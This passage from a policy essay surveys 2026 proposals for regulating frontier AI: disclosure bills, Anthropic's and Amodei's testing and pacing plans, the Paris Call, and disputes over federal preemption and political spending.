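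Some people doubted that Amodei should be the one to propose the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race could make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have outsiders check what the companies do, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong.

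Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, also sought more than disclosure. The signers of a September letter on his New York State Assembly (2026) page called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing development, with independent verification. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but did not see the framework as a replacement for government action.

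#### Disclosure bills continue

The four senators who had compared system cards to nutrition labels did not join this shift. In late September they introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act (ASTA), which would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The companies would have to publish information about user data, safeguards and risks (Walter, 2026, *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*). This approach follows from the senators' earlier concern about children and chatbots, since a parent can use a label when choosing an app. A label does little for someone harmed by a cyberattack that a stranger's model carried out.

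Supporters of binding rules are also still interested in disclosure. In October Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had published the letter to the Senate, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Anyone writing a rule about automated research will need to know how much of it is happening.

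Anthropic sent lawmakers its own proposed law that month, with disclosure now one of several duties. A spokesperson said developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

In November, Amodei (2026) added demands in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. METR's reviews of Anthropic had exposed a weakness of disclosure, that outsiders see only what a company chooses to show them, and the access requirement addresses it.

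Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is stronger here than it was against SB 53. A waiting period or a blocked training run can hold a competitor back, and a company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers will accommodate embedded evaluators more easily. Amodei could reply that the rules would bind Anthropic too, and that the leading company loses the most from a delay. Whether that is true depends on details such as who has to wait and which models count as much stronger.

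Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Nobody can fine a company for breaking its promise to share alerts.

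| 2026 proposal | Main demands | Would the government judge safety? |
|---|---|---|
| **H.R. 8094 (March)** | Publish training data sources, test results and known risks | No |
| **Amodei's plan (June)** | Outside testing, security standards and incident reports | Yes, and it could block a release |
| **AI Incident Reporting Act (June)** | Report listed incidents within seven days | No |
| **ASTA (September)** | Publish information about user data, safeguards and risks | Not on the sponsors' description |
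| **Amodei's principles (November)** | Risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a wait between models | Yes, and it could block risky training |
| **Paris Call (November)** | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | No, and it is voluntary |

### Who would write the rules?

Much of the argument over disclosure is about federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Companies can support a federal disclosure rule because they favor disclosure or because they expect it to replace stricter state laws. Preemption was the most fully specified part of the blueprint for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June 2026, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

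Advocates of binding rules have noticed the same possibility. ARI argues that a federal law must not override any state law on frontier AI unless it meets ARI's minimum conditions. Even then, ARI says, it should override only state rules on the functions it takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. The letter to the Senate likewise asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

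Both sides have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and chose Bores as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The companies therefore disagree about regulation much more than their shared support for "transparency" suggests.

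The usual argument for federal override of state laws is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. That is reasonable for AI law in general, but rather weak for the three frontier disclosure laws that states have passed. These laws are so alike that a developer that writes one careful report within 72 hours can meet all the ordinary deadlines and send mostly the same report to each state. The audits in Illinois are a real difference, and another state could add a more awkward requirement next year. Congress could address this by having every state accept one common report, while leaving each state free to demand safer conduct.
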